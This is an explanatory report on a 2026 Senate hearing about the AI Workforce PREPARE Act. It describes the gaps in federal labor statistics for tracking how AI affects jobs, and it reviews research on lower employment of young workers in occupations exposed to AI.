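# The push in Congress for better federal data on AI and US jobs

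## What happened in Congress in July 2026?

On 29 July 2026, a US Senate subcommittee held a hearing on how AI is changing American jobs. Its chairman, Jim Banks (Republican, Indiana), and its senior minority member, John Hickenlooper (Democrat, Colorado), urged support for the AI Workforce PREPARE Act (S. 3339), which they had introduced with two colleagues in December 2025. The bill would mainly require federal agencies to find out more about where employers use AI, how it changes the work people do, and which occupations may grow or shrink as a result.

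Much of that work would fall to the Bureau of Labor Statistics (BLS), part of the Labor Department, and the Census Bureau, part of the Commerce Department. BLS produces the official figures on employment, wages and job openings, and projects how many people each occupation will employ. The Census Bureau surveys households and businesses and links administrative records. BLS publishes the unemployment rate, which comes from a monthly household survey, the Current Population Survey. The Census Bureau uses its Business Trends and Outlook Survey to ask firms whether they use AI. Data on unemployment and on firms' AI use therefore come from separate surveys, with different questions and respondents.

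### The hearing

The Subcommittee on Employment and Workplace Safety, part of the Senate's Committee on Health, Education, Labor, and Pensions (HELP), heard five witnesses. *The Impact of AI on the Workforce* (Senate HELP Committee, 2026) lists their names and posts. Ken Clark runs EmployIndy, the workforce board for Indianapolis, which connects local employers, schools and job seekers. Carol Rogers directs the Indiana Business Research Center. Liya Palagashvili, a labor economist, heads the Labor Policy Project at the Mercatus Center, a think tank at George Mason University. Jonathan Liebert is chief executive of the Better Business Bureau of Southern Colorado. Justin Heck leads research at Opportunity@Work, a nonprofit that wants employers to hire for skills instead of degrees.

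All five witnesses used labor statistics or the training programs that depend on them. The senators heard at length what people want from the data, but nobody from BLS or the Census Bureau testified about what the agencies could deliver.

Banks said in his opening statement that the mass displacement some people predict had not begun (Office of Senator Jim Banks, *Senator Banks Holds Hearing on The Impact of AI on the Workforce*, 2026). Entry-level hiring was somewhat weaker, he said, with AI as one cause among several, and AI was changing tasks more than jobs. He complained that existing statistics too often fail to show how the tasks in an occupation are changing, what skills employers need, which occupations will grow or shrink, and how workers move around the labor market because of AI. He wanted more expertise at the two agencies, more data sharing with state and local governments, and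 more collaboration with private researchers. He argued that billions of dollars in training money depend on good data, and he tied the effort to competition with China. "Informed policy starts with good data," Hickenlooper said, as quoted in Roll Call's *Lawmakers want better data on AI’s workforce impacts* (2026).

The other senators raised a wider range of topics, according to the transcript in Rev's *AI Effects on Workforce Hearing*. Tammy Baldwin, a Wisconsin Democrat, asked what is missing from current data, and Maggie Hassan, a New Hampshire Democrat and co-sponsor of the bill, asked which federal gaps are the most urgent. Roger Marshall, a Kansas Republican, asked how community colleges could quickly retrain data-entry workers who lose their jobs. He also wondered where experienced accountants will come from if firms get rid of the junior ones. Jon Husted, an Ohio Republican and another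 co-sponsor, doubted that AI was affecting the number of jobs at all, since unemployment in Ohio was close to a record low. But he thought good data would help people find their own way through a job market that changes faster than any agency can follow. Tim Kaine, a Virginia Democrat, worried about young workers and suggested studying the armed forces, which always need new recruits and train all of them.

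Lisa Blunt Rochester, a Delaware Democrat who sat in as a guest, asked which existing data collections the government must not stop. Palagashvili replied that nearly everything she relies on is a federal statistical product.

### Tasks, occupations and exposure

Most of the testimony relied on a distinction between tasks and occupations. A task is one piece of work, such as summarizing a patient's records, while an occupation is a category of jobs, such as nursing. In her written testimony, *AI and the American Workforce*, Palagashvili (2026) wrote that "a job is a bundle of tasks" and that automating some of them does not mean the occupation disappears. The effect on employment depends on which tasks AI takes over, how the remaining ones fit together, whether higher productivity increases demand, and how firms reorganize the work.

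People most often leave out demand. Suppose AI halves the time a consulting firm needs to write a report. If the firm sells the same number of reports, it needs half as many hours of writing. If lower prices let it sell twice as many, it needs as many hours as before. The technology is the same in both cases, so studying its abilities can't show which will happen.

Researchers often start from AI's abilities because those are easier to assess. They take the tasks that make up an occupation, judge which of them AI could do or assist with, and combine the judgments into a score for the occupation's "exposure" to AI. A high score means that AI could do or assist with much of the work, not that any employer has bought the software or that anyone has lost a job. Heck (2026), in *Written Testimony of Justin Heck*, told the subcommittee that exposure by itself does not predict whether workers will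 be displaced, earn higher wages, have their jobs redesigned or move successfully to another job.

Economists also separate automation, where AI does a task in a worker's place, from augmentation, where AI helps the worker do it. *Written Testimony of Ken Clark* (Clark, 2026) gives an example of augmentation from a new hospital in Indianapolis. AI tools there will pull information from patient records and draft summaries for staff to review, which should leave nurses with less paperwork and more time at the bedside.

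Heck's example fits the distinction less well. Customer service representatives often come from jobs such as cashier or receptionist, and by dealing with angry callers they learn to persuade and to think under pressure. Those skills qualify them for better-paid work in sales or human resources. If a representative spends the day overseeing an AI system that takes the calls, the job still exists, but the worker may no longer learn what the next job requires. "AI is exceptionally good at removing the hard parts," Heck wrote, and those were the parts workers learned from. A count of jobs would not show this loss, and the worker might discover it only years later, when applying for the next position.

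### What the witnesses agreed on

No witness argued that AI had already caused mass unemployment. Palagashvili wrote that the early evidence "does not yet show broad AI-driven employment loss", and Clark expected AI to reshape far more jobs than it replaces. Their shared worry was about the junior jobs in which people gain the experience that senior jobs demand. The day after the hearing, the Office of Senator Jim Banks summarized the testimony in *Sen. Banks Examines How AI is Reshaping America's Workforce* (2026), saying that AI is transforming tasks more than replacing workers and that entry-level hiring needs closer attention. That summary is fair but slightly optimistic. Heck thought AI could strengthen careers as well as damage them, but he called augmentation a possibility and "not the default".

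The witnesses also agreed that current statistics are inadequate, which is in slight tension with their first conclusion. If the data cannot show how AI affects the work people do in their jobs, the absence of a visible effect is less reassuring. Very large job losses would raise the unemployment rate whatever their cause, but a slow change in who gets hired, or in what people learn in their first job, could go on for a long time before any headline figure moved.

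The bill had general but not uniform support. Clark backed it outright, arguing that workforce boards need to see disruption coming before workers lose their jobs. The layoff notices and labor market reports they use today mostly describe what has already happened. Heck called the bill "an important step". Palagashvili thought it moved in the right direction and added five priorities, beginning with a secure link between firms' survey answers about AI and records of their hiring and pay. In *Written Testimony of Jonathan A. Liebert* (2026), Liebert did not name the bill but asked for "timely, task-level, and geographically detailed data", and he told Hassan at the hearing that he supported her effort.

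Rogers had the most detailed reservations about S. 3339. In *Written Testimony of Carol O. Rogers*, Rogers (2026) described it as "at its core, a data bill" and accepted its premise that policymakers lack the data and forecasts they need. But she thought the bill does not fully resolve whether the federal and state data systems it would rely on can produce timely and reliable signals about AI. She wrote that the pay records states already hold are, in her experience, better than Washington tends to realize, but that the official classification of occupations changes too slowly and employers' own reports follow no common standard. She also explained that an error in the federal projections could put an individual worker in the wrong training course, because states would use the projections to decide which occupations count as in demand, and those lists determine which courses federal money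 supports.

### From the bill's introduction to the hearing

Banks introduced the bill on 3 December 2025 with Hassan, Hickenlooper and Husted, and Marshall has since joined them. The sponsors' reasons overlap only in part. Hickenlooper spoke of a roadmap for workers, employers and educators, while Banks and Husted spoke of keeping the United States ahead of its rivals, according to the Office of Senator John Hickenlooper's *Hickenlooper, Banks, Hassan, Husted Introduce Bipartisan Bill to Better Forecast AI’s Impact* (2025). Hassan wanted to ensure that more automation does not leave families with fewer jobs, according to Nextgov/FCW's *AI’s impact on US workforce receives renewed legislative scrutiny*. At the July hearing she went further and presented the bill as a way to hold large corporations accountable when they replace workers with AI. A bill about data suits this coalition because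 its members can agree that the facts are missing before they settle how to respond to them.

The U.S. Senate's *AI Workforce PREPARE Act* (in full, the AI Workforce Projections, Research, and Evaluations to Promote AI Readiness and Employment Act) has four titles. Under Title I, the Labor Department would consult experts, hire AI specialists and set up an AI Workforce Research Hub, and the Census Bureau would run a pilot project to track workers' moves between occupations. Title II covers data collection through surveys, prize competitions, voluntary data-sharing by companies, and a new disclosure in the notices that employers must give before mass layoffs. Title III covers forecasts of employment by occupation. The remaining provisions call for studies of how better forecasts could guide training grants and how to retrain displaced workers quickly.

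Early in 2026 Congress passed the Consolidated Appropriations Act, 2026 (Public Law 119-75), which funds the Labor Department among others. The joint explanatory statement that accompanied it "encourages BLS" to study AI's effects on the economy, particularly which jobs it destroys, creates or displaces. Lawmakers use such statements to tell agencies what they want done, but the statements are not part of the law's text, and "encourages" is mild wording even for them.

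At about the same time, on 3 February 2026, a subcommittee of the House Committee on Education and Workforce held a hearing on the adoption of AI at work. Sharfuddin (2026), a colleague of Palagashvili's at the Mercatus Center, testified that the country needs better federal measurement of AI use by firms and workers before anyone can evaluate its effects.

In March a bipartisan group of senators, including Hickenlooper, wrote to the Labor Secretary and the heads of BLS and the Census Bureau to try to get some of the same results without waiting for a new law. The letter appears in the Office of Senator John Hickenlooper's *Hickenlooper, Colleagues Demand Better Data on AI Workforce Impact* (2026), dated 16 March. The senators wrote that the agencies' work on AI "significantly lags behind non-governmental labor market data" and proposed additions to several existing surveys. They cited the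 explanatory statement as their authority and called it a "directive", which is rather stronger than the statement's wording.

A second House hearing followed on 15 April, before the Workforce Protections Subcommittee. Its chairman, the Pennsylvania Republican Ryan Mackenzie, also asked for better data. In *Opening Statement of Chairman Ryan Mackenzie*, Mackenzie (2026) said Congress needs more insight into AI's effects "before offering legislative solutions". The lack of data can thus be a reason both to pass a measurement bill now and to hold off on everything else. Mackenzie also passed on concerns that state rules on AI were becoming an inconsistent patchwork.

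### Where the bill stands

The July hearing did not advance the bill, because senators take testimony at a hearing and a committee votes on a bill at a separate meeting, called a markup. In early July 2026, seven months after its introduction, S. 3339 had gone no further than referral to the HELP Committee. LegiScan's *AI Workforce PREPARE Act* (2025), a bill-tracking entry, showed only the introduced text and no amendments. On 30 July, Banks's staff were still describing what the bill "would" do.

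By December 2026, the PREPARE Act was also running short of time. To become law, a bill must pass both chambers in identical words and then normally be signed by the president. Sponsors who are short of time often try to attach their text to a larger bill that Congress has to pass anyway, such as a spending or defense bill. Any bill that has not passed both chambers when the 119th Congress ends on 3 January 2027 will expire. If the PREPARE Act expires, its sponsors would have to reintroduce it in the next Congress under a new number, and it would start over in committee. The explanatory statement and the March letter do not depend on the bill, but neither requires BLS or the Census Bureau to collect anything new.

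## What can federal statistics show about AI and jobs now?

Federal statistics show fairly well how many Americans work, in which occupations and industries, and for what pay. Since 2023 they have also given a rough idea of how many businesses use AI. No regular series links the two, so nobody can look up whether firms that adopted AI later hired fewer people than firms that didn't. Sharfuddin (2026) wrote in *Building an AI-Ready America* that this gap exists because the government built its labor statistics largely to count jobs, and much less to measure how people do them.

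### Asking households

For the Current Population Survey (CPS), Census Bureau interviewers contact about 60,000 households a month on behalf of BLS. They ask whether each adult worked in a particular week, for how many hours, and in which occupation and industry. If someone was out of work, they ask whether that person had lost a job or left one. The survey includes the self-employed, whom employers' payroll records leave out. When Sharfuddin testified in February 2026, it had no regular questions on whether AI had changed a worker's tasks or tools. Palagashvili pointed out that it also doesn't show whether people who move into self-employment saw an opportunity or simply couldn't get hired.

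A sample of 60,000 households is large enough to estimate the national unemployment rate but far too small to track young people in particular occupations, which was the Senate witnesses' concern. Roughly a third of the households don't respond, and the rest contain about one in 3,000 American workers. If an occupation employs 150,000 people aged 22 to 25, a month's sample would include about 50 of them. If AI eliminated a tenth of those jobs, the expected number would drop to 45. But chance alone typically moves a count of 50 by about seven in either direction (roughly the square root of the count), so a loss of 15,000 jobs would be hard to tell from chance.

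Most households stay in the sample from one month to the next, so estimates of monthly change are somewhat steadier than this simple calculation implies. Researchers can also pool a year of interviews to get a usable number, but that number is an average over the year and hides a sudden drop in one month.

The Census Bureau does ask about AI in a newer, smaller survey, the Household Trends and Outlook Pulse Survey. About 30,000 households took part in June 2025, according to the bureau's *New Data Released From Household Trends and Outlook Pulse Survey* (2026), though the results came out only in April 2026. USAFacts' *How many Americans are using AI* reports that 57 percent of adults in that round said someone in their household had used AI in the previous two months. That figure includes use for homework and web searches as well as paid work.

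The March 2026 round is more useful because the Bureau asked workers about 11 specific job tasks. About 55 percent had used AI at work for at least one of them, according to the Census Bureau's *About a Third of Workers Who Used AI in the Last Week* (August 2026). The most common task was searching for information or technical help, at 37 percent, followed by writing and generating ideas, at 32 percent each. Only 12 percent had used AI for customer support, CBS News reported. Among workers with at least a bachelor's degree, 46 percent had used AI to interpret, translate or summarize information, compared with 16 percent of those with a high school diploma or less.

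Of the 55 percent of workers counted as AI users, three in ten had not used AI at work in the previous week, and only 24 percent had used it every day. So about 39 percent of all workers used AI on the job that week, and about 13 percent used it daily. The same answers can therefore support a high or a low estimate, depending on how recently or how often someone must use AI to be counted.

The Bureau also asked workers who had used AI in the past week how many more hours they would have needed without it. A quarter said less than one hour, 31 percent said one to two hours, and 30 percent said three hours or more. Ten percent said AI had saved them no time, and 3 percent said they had needed extra time. These figures are workers' estimates, and the published results don't show how the saved time was used. Employers might have used it to take on more work or to manage with fewer people. Anyone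 whom AI had kept out of a job would not be among the workers who answered.

### Asking employers

BLS runs the Job Openings and Labor Turnover Survey (JOLTS), in which about 21,000 workplaces report each month how many jobs they have open, how many people they hired and how many left. It divides departures into quits, layoffs and discharges, and others, including retirements. JOLTS is good at showing when firms have stopped hiring without firing anyone, which is what a slow effect of AI might look like. But the survey has no question about AI, and BLS publishes the results by industry, region and size of workplace, not by occupation or age. If accounting firms stopped hiring juniors, the change would not be visible in the total for professional and business services.

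The Census Bureau has put its AI questions mainly into two business surveys. One is the Annual Business Survey, which it conducts with the National Science Foundation. Firms are legally required to answer it, and in some years it covers new technologies in detail. Its results come out slowly. Those that Sharfuddin gave Congress in 2026 were for 2018, four years before ChatGPT was released. Fewer than 6 percent of firms used AI-related technologies that year, but they employed just over 18 percent of workers. The survey records whether firms adopted AI, but not whether they redesigned jobs, hired differently or changed pay.

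The Business Trends and Outlook Survey (BTOS) is much faster. Every year the Census Bureau draws a sample of about 1.2 million businesses with employees and divides it into six panels, according to its *Business Trends and Outlook Survey Methodology* (2026). It contacts one panel of about 200,000 businesses every two weeks, so each business hears from it every 12 weeks. The survey has 24 questions on subjects such as demand, hiring difficulties and changes in employment. The regular AI questions are whether the business used AI in the past two weeks and whether it expects to within six months.

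Firms' stated plans to use AI have predicted their actual use fairly well so far. At the start of 2025, around 9 percent of firms planned to use AI within six months, and by the end of June about that share did, according to the Federal Reserve (2026). The Census Bureau's *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (2026) puts the share expecting to use AI at 20 to 23 percent between December 2025 and May 2026. Actual use rose above 23 percent in late summer.

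The survey counts a company as using AI whether one manager once asked a chatbot for a slogan or the company has automated its call center. It excludes farms, government bodies and businesses without employees, including the freelancers Palagashvili studies. Each business spends a year in the sample and then at least a year out of it, so the survey can't follow a firm for long after it adopts AI.

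The survey is also voluntary, and the Bureau gives more weight to the businesses that answer to make up for those that don't. It adjusts by state, sector and three size classes, the largest of which is 20 or more employees. A workplace with 25 people is therefore in the same class as one with 2,500, although large firms use AI far more. *The U.S. Census Bureau and “Super Intelligence”* (Willison, 2026) reports a six-survey average in which about 41 percent of businesses with at least 250 employees were using AI by early October 2026, against 21 percent of those with five to nine.

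The breakdowns by state and sector can also mislead because they exclude some businesses. The Bureau leaves any business that operates in more than one state out of the state figures, and any business that spans several sectors out of the sector figures. Rogers showed the senators a map for February 2026 with AI use ranging from 11.1 percent of firms in Arkansas to 28.8 percent in Massachusetts. The map omits national banks and retail chains, which employ many people in both states and probably use AI more than the local firms that remain.

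Sector rates are noisy as well, with a typical chance error of about 1 to 3 percentage points, according to the Economic Innovation Group (EIG), a think tank. In the period ending 3 May 2026, 39.7 percent of information businesses and 33.9 percent of finance and insurance businesses used AI. The Bureau detected no significant change in either rate since December.

The Bureau has twice added a longer set of AI questions for 12 weeks, in the winter of 2023–24 and from 17 November 2025 to 8 February 2026. The second supplement covered AI use in 15 business functions, such as customer service and human resources, along with training, changes to workflows and why some firms did not use AI. Both times, the Bureau asked how AI had affected the business's total employment over the previous six months. In the latest round, 2.3 percent reported an increase, 2.0 percent a decrease and 95.7 percent no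 change, close to the answers two years earlier (Tabarrok 2026, *AI and Employment*).

This is the most direct question about AI and jobs in these surveys. But the percentages count firms equally, whatever their size, and show only the direction of the change. A company that added one job because of AI would offset a company that cut 500. The answer also depends on a manager's opinion about what employment would have been without AI, and a manager who has only been slower to fill vacancies may not attribute this to AI.

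### One question, three wordings

Until the autumn of 2025, the Census Bureau asked whether a business had used AI "in producing goods or services". A firm that used it only to draft emails or screen job applicants could reasonably answer no. In November 2025 the Bureau changed the phrase to "any of its business functions", and the share answering yes rose from 10 to 17 percent. Palagashvili told the senators that the increase reflected a change in measurement, not a sudden change in the economy.

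She was right, though the two wordings can't be compared directly. The federal shutdown stopped collection for six weeks, and the survey resumed with the new wording, so businesses never answered both versions in the same period. Over the next 46 weeks the rate rose from 17.3 to 24.6 percent, or about one point every six weeks. If use grew at that pace during the shutdown, real growth accounts for about one point of the jump and the new wording for nearly all the rest. The Bureau now treats the answers as a new series, so it is wrong to chart the results from before and after November 2025 as a single line.

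The wording changed again a year later. On 29 September 2026 President Trump signed an order telling the executive branch to write "Super Intelligence" instead of "Artificial Intelligence". The order keeps the existing legal definition, as Inside the Suits' *The government stops saying AI* (2026) noted. Since 19 October the Bureau has asked businesses whether they used "Super Intelligence or SI", with a reminder that the term used to be AI. Willison's quotations show that the examples in the question changed too. The old ones included machine learning and voice recognition, while the new ones include generative tools for marketing and coding, which a small business may recognize more easily.

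The share of businesses answering yes hardly changed with the new wording, though an unfamiliar name might have lowered it and familiar examples might have raised it. Census data in Kent Applied's *Healthcare's AI use, every two weeks* show 24.6 percent in the last survey with the old wording, then 24.2 percent, and 25.0 percent for the two weeks ending 1 November 2026. The share answering "do not know" rose to 13.9 percent, according to IBTimes UK's *More US Businesses Say They 'Do Not Know' Whether They Use AI* (2026), which adds that nobody has established a link to the new name. That is a lot of uncertainty when only a quarter of businesses answer yes. Some of it may have little to do with the wording, since people don't always know that the software they already use contains AI.

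Differences between surveys are larger still. Palagashvili testified that estimates of the share of businesses using AI in 2025 ran from 9 to 78 percent, depending on the source and the definition. *Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy* (Allen 2026) compared three surveys from the end of that year. The BTOS found that about 18 percent of firms used AI. The Real-Time Population Survey, which questions individuals, found that about 41 percent of workers used generative AI for their jobs. The 78 percent figure came from the Survey of Business Uncertainty, in which the Federal Reserve Bank of Atlanta questions senior executives.

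Much of the gap comes from how each survey counts firms, as Brown (2026) explains in *Every AI Adoption Number Is True*. The BTOS counts every firm once, while the Atlanta survey weights firms by their number of employees. If nine firms have ten employees each, one has 910, and only the big one uses AI, then 10 percent of firms use AI, but 91 percent of employees work for a firm that uses it. Weighting can't explain the whole gap, because weighting the Census Bureau's figure by employment raises it only from 18 to about 32 percent (JBizNews, 2026), which is less than half of 78 percent. The rest presumably comes from differences in who answers and what they count as use.

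Payment data provide a different estimate of how many businesses use AI. The FRED Blog's *Which businesses are using AI technology?* (2026) reports that more than half of businesses paid for an AI product or service in September 2026. The figure comes from Ramp, a corporate card provider whose customers are not a random sample of American firms, and it excludes the use of free tools.

None of these percentages measures how much work AI does. Rogers cited an estimate that 62 percent of adults under 65 use generative AI but people spend 6.3 percent of all working hours using it. Hours matter more for questions about jobs, but the regular federal surveys of businesses don't collect them.

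### Wage records and what the Census Bureau builds from them

Employers must report to their state every quarter how much they paid each worker, because unemployment benefits depend on past earnings. These wage records cover nearly all private payroll jobs, and since they are not a sample, they have no sampling error. Rogers, who works with Indiana's records, described such records as among the most complete "real-time pictures of the American labor market". They are not strictly real-time, since employers file them after the quarter has ended, but she is surely right that they offer detail by industry and place that no national survey can match.

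In most states, however, employers do not have to report workers' occupations or hours, so a fall in quarterly pay could mean a lower wage or fewer shifts. States also differ in their definitions, industry coding and computer capacity. Rogers thinks this problem can be solved if the federal government pays for the work. The wage records also omit the self-employed, so a graduate who fails to find a payroll job and starts freelancing does not appear in them, nor does one who gives up and goes back to college.

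The Census Bureau combines the states' records in its Longitudinal Employer-Household Dynamics (LEHD) program. It links each worker's pay to the employer's industry, location and size and to the worker's age, sex and education, and can follow people from job to job. The bureau uses these linked data to publish the Quarterly Workforce Indicators, which give employment, hires, separations and earnings for groups as specific as workers aged 22 to 24 in one industry in one county. The indicators come out months after the quarter they describe.

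Neither of the two best federal sources is enough to answer the question about young workers in exposed occupations. The CPS, which records occupation, surveys too few young people. The Quarterly Workforce Indicators cover nearly all young people on payrolls but do not include their occupations. Researchers can use industry as a substitute, but one insurance company may employ programmers, claims clerks and janitors, whose work AI affects very differently.

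The linked records contain nothing about AI either, although the Census Bureau also holds the BTOS answers. Still, Jarmin said in *The Double Whammy of AI for Official Statistics*, a presentation on the Bureau's work, that the position is better now than in 1999, during the last technology boom, partly because the linked data are already mature.

### Occupation codes and task lists

Federal agencies classify jobs using the Standard Occupational Classification, which sorts all paid work into 867 detailed occupations. They last revised it in 2018 and plan the next revision for 2028, so an occupation can look stable in the data long after AI has changed the tasks it involves. A new kind of job, such as supervising a team of AI agents, has to go into one of the 2018 categories, and two people classifying it may well choose different ones.

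O*NET, a database that the Labor Department sponsors, comes closer than any other federal source to describing what people do at work. For each occupation, it lists the typical tasks, skills and tools, mostly from questionnaires that workers and occupational experts fill in. It also includes ratings of each task's importance and frequency. Researchers who calculate AI exposure usually start from its task lists, and Rogers would like BLS to use it more.

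But O*NET only describes a typical job. It does not record how many hours customer service agents across the country spend on billing questions, or how many of those hours software has taken over since last year. The Labor Department updates only some occupations each year, so some task lists are older than others. An exposure score based on an old list may rate AI's ability to do tasks that workers no longer do.

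### What each source would record at one firm

A hypothetical firm has 100 customer service agents, each working 40 hours a week. It installs an AI system that takes over 40 percent of their task hours, or 1,600 of the weekly 4,000. If the number of customers stayed the same, 60 agents could do the remaining work. The firm lays nobody off, but it doesn't replace the 15 agents who quit during the year, a normal number for the firm. The 85 who stay work 3,400 hours a week. The old work takes 2,400 of those hours, and they spend the other 1,000 on difficult complaints and on answering faster.

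| Source | What it would record | What would be missing |
|---|---|---|
| CPS | Most likely nothing, since the chance that a month's sample includes even one of the agents is about 1 in 30. That agent would report the same occupation as before | Any change in tasks |
| JOLTS | If the firm is in the sample, 15 quits over the year, with no hires, openings or layoffs for these jobs | The occupation, and why the openings disappeared |
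| BTOS | If the firm answers, "yes" to AI use, and employment unchanged or slightly down in the past two weeks | How much work AI took over, and whose |
| Annual Business Survey | If the firm is in the sample, its use of AI and its number of employees, published long afterwards | Who left, and whether the firm replaced them |
| State wage records | 100 agents' pay entries shrinking to 85, and new pay entries for leavers who took another job in the state | The occupation, in most states, and any sign of AI |
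| LEHD and Quarterly Workforce Indicators | 15 separations and no matching hires, added to those of other firms in the industry and county | The occupation, and any sign of AI |
| Occupational classification and O*NET | The same occupation code and, until the next update, the same task list | The 1,600 hours that moved to software |

A competitor might also have lost 15 of its 100 agents, but because it sent some of its calls to a contractor abroad. If it uses AI to write marketing copy, its entries in the table would be the same as the first company's. Joining the BTOS answers to the wage records would not distinguish them, because both would appear as AI users that shrank. With data on thousands of firms, researchers could compare AI users with similar firms that don't use AI, and job losses to contractors abroad might be about the same in both groups. That would provide evidence about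 the average effect of AI use, but would still not show what happened at either company.

The BTOS supplement would come closest, if the Census Bureau were running it that year. The firm's manager could honestly answer the supplement's question about how AI had affected total employment with either "decreased", because there are 15 fewer agents, or "no change", because nobody lost their job to AI.

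The 15 people the firm would otherwise have hired lost the most from its decision. Some found other work, perhaps at lower pay, and some are still looking. A bigger CPS would include more of them. But the firm never advertised the jobs, so these people never heard of them and couldn't tell an interviewer that AI was the reason they weren't hired.

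## What does the evidence so far say about AI and employment?

The main studies of American jobs have found no large economy-wide job losses from AI. Several have found that employment of people in their early twenties has lagged in the occupations most exposed to AI, mainly because firms are hiring fewer of them. Economists disagree about how much of this is due to AI. The witnesses at the July hearing described the evidence fairly, but an update to the best-known study, published two weeks later, showed that the gap had grown.

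### The whole economy

If AI were automating jobs on a large scale, the occupations it can most easily automate should make up a shrinking share of employment. Researchers at the Budget Lab at Yale found that the mix of occupations stayed mostly stable in the 33 months after ChatGPT's release in November 2022, as they explain in Brookings' *New data show no AI jobs apocalypse for now*. That period ended in August 2025, and AI has improved a lot since. A stable mix of occupations could also hide a change in who holds the jobs, such as a shift from beginners to experienced workers.

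In *Labor Market Impacts of AI*, Massenkoff and McCrory of Anthropic (2026) looked at unemployment instead. They used records of what people ask Claude, Anthropic's AI model, to do. They counted a task as exposed if a language model could in theory at least halve the time it takes and people often use Claude for it at work. Uses that automate a task counted fully, and uses that help a worker do it counted half. Computer programmers were the most exposed, with 75 percent of their tasks covered. About 30 percent of workers, including cooks and bartenders, had zero exposure by this measure.

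Massenkoff and McCrory then used the CPS to compare unemployment among the most exposed quarter of workers with unemployment among workers with no exposure. The gap had hardly changed since ChatGPT's release. Their method could detect a change of about one percentage point, so AI could have put one in 200 exposed workers out of a job without their noticing.

Two notes by Federal Reserve staff also found little sign of an effect on total employment. The first, from March 2026, compared AI adoption with job postings and concluded that if AI had badly hurt some occupations, firms had made up for it by advertising other jobs. The second, *The AI Buildout and the Economy* (Soto, Thieu and Allen, July 2026), described the economy as still in a "buildout phase". Companies were spending heavily on data centers and more firms were using AI, but productivity in exposed sectors such as finance was still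 close to its earlier trend. Soto, Thieu and Allen would take a lasting change in the labor market for exposed groups as one sign that this phase was ending. Such a change may already have begun for people in their early twenties.

The official monthly payroll count can't show whether AI has reduced total employment because, as the Congressional Research Service (2026) points out, it does not record why employment changed. Researchers would need to know which firms and workers use AI, and then follow their jobs and pay. Denmark has such data. According to the Foundation for American Innovation's *The Bottom Rung*, researchers there surveyed 25,000 people in 11 occupations exposed to AI, matched their answers to government records of hours and earnings, and found that adopting AI had no effect on either. Palagashvili cited this work in her testimony as "linked administrative evidence", without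 mentioning that it was Danish. The finding is reassuring about people who already have jobs, but much less so about people whom firms might have hired without AI.

### What employers report

In *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion*, Bonney, Breaux and colleagues (2026) analyzed the Census Bureau's second AI supplement, in which about 95 percent of AI-using firms reported no change in total employment. In the July version of their paper, which Palagashvili cited, 44 percent of firms were using AI to augment workers, 11 percent had used it to create new tasks, and 10 percent had used it to replace existing tasks. In an earlier summary, Bonney and colleagues put the share using AI to augment tasks at 91 percent.

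The two figures for augmentation probably have different bases. If the 44 percent is a share of all AI-using firms and the 91 percent is a share of those that noticed any effect on tasks, then about half of AI users noticed no such effect. Of the firms that had replaced tasks, 71 percent had replaced only a small number. So perhaps three in every 100 AI-using firms had replaced more than a few tasks, which makes it less surprising that only about two in 100 reported a fall in employment.

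These numbers come from about 117,000 businesses, roughly 10 percent of those the Bureau contacted, and many of the businesses that responded barely use AI. In *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion*, firms that used AI in more parts of the business, or invested more in it, were more likely to report that it had reduced employment. Cuts may spread as other firms catch up. Firms already intent on cutting costs may also be the ones that invest most in AI.

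Most firms have not invested much in AI yet. The New York Fed (2026) found in August that 51 percent of manufacturers in its region used AI, up from 26 percent a year earlier. But more than 90 percent of manufacturers and three-quarters of service firms called their investment in it minimal to modest.

Employers' forecasts have not been much help. *Tasks versus Jobs?*, an earlier paper by Bonney, Goldschlag and others on a Census Bureau survey, found that about 5 percent of AI-using firms had seen employment change because of AI. Firms expected this share to reach 12 percent in the near future, but it was still under 5 percent in the latest supplement. However, many firms had started using AI in between, and they may use it less heavily than early adopters do. In the NBER's *Global Evidence on Business Use of AI*, most executives surveyed in several countries around the end of 2025 expected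 AI to have no effect on their firms' employment over the next three years. About a fifth expected a reduction, and far fewer expected an increase.

If researchers could link each firm's survey answers to its payroll records, they could check whether firms that report no change have stopped hiring junior workers.

### Young workers in exposed occupations

The most detailed evidence on young workers comes from ADP, which runs payrolls for firms employing more than 26 million Americans. *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026) tracks between 3.5 and 5 million full-time workers a month at a fixed set of firms from January 2021 to June 2026. The records include age and job title every month, which no federal source offers on this scale. The three Stanford economists sorted occupations into five groups by AI exposure, using ratings of how far a language model could speed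 up each task.

Total employment at these firms rose by about 6 percent between November 2022 and June 2026, and by about 4 percent in the most exposed group of occupations. Among workers aged 22 to 25, employment fell by about 11 percent in the two most exposed groups and grew by about 10 percent in the other three. The economists say that employment of young workers in the exposed occupations is therefore 19 percent below where it would be if it had kept pace with the others (89 jobs instead of 110 for every 100 in November 2022). Experienced workers show no comparable gap.

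The 19 percent figure compares exposed occupations with unexposed ones, so it is not the share of young people in exposed occupations who lost their jobs. Suppose each group of occupations employs 100 young people, and ten people who would once have started in an exposed occupation now start in an unexposed one. Exposed occupations then employ 90 and unexposed ones 110, a gap of 18 percent, though everyone has a job. The real numbers are close to this example, with total employment of 22- to 25-year-olds at the ADP firms falling by only 1.9 percent.

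Young people still fell behind older workers, because employment grew in every older age group, by as much as 11 percent. Someone who trained as a programmer but ends up stocking shelves has also lost something, even if total employment is unchanged.

Firms reduced the number of young workers mainly by hiring fewer. The rate at which young people in exposed occupations left or lost their jobs fell at least as much as it did for young people in the least exposed occupations. But a study of unemployment claims in California, which Brynjolfsson and colleagues mention, found suggestive evidence of more layoffs among exposed workers with college degrees.

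The best evidence that AI is involved comes from differences in how people use it. Brynjolfsson and colleagues used Anthropic's records to estimate how often people in each occupation use Claude to automate tasks and how often they use it for help. For workers aged 22 to 25, each additional standard deviation of automation was associated with about 10 percentage points less employment growth. The association weakened steadily with age. Using Claude for help was not associated with job losses among young workers, and was associated with slightly faster employment growth for workers over 40. One possible reason for the differences by age is that AI can easily reproduce textbook knowledge, which is most of what new graduates have to offer, but not knowledge gained through years of practice.

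The headline figure in the study's first version, from August 2025, was 13 percent, but that estimate was adjusted for changes that affected a whole firm, and the 19 percent is not. Without the adjustment, the August 2025 figure would have been 15 percent, so the gap has widened by four points, not six. The adjusted estimates still point in the same direction, but *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young Workers*, the economists' August 2026 summary, says they have become more sensitive to how they are calculated.

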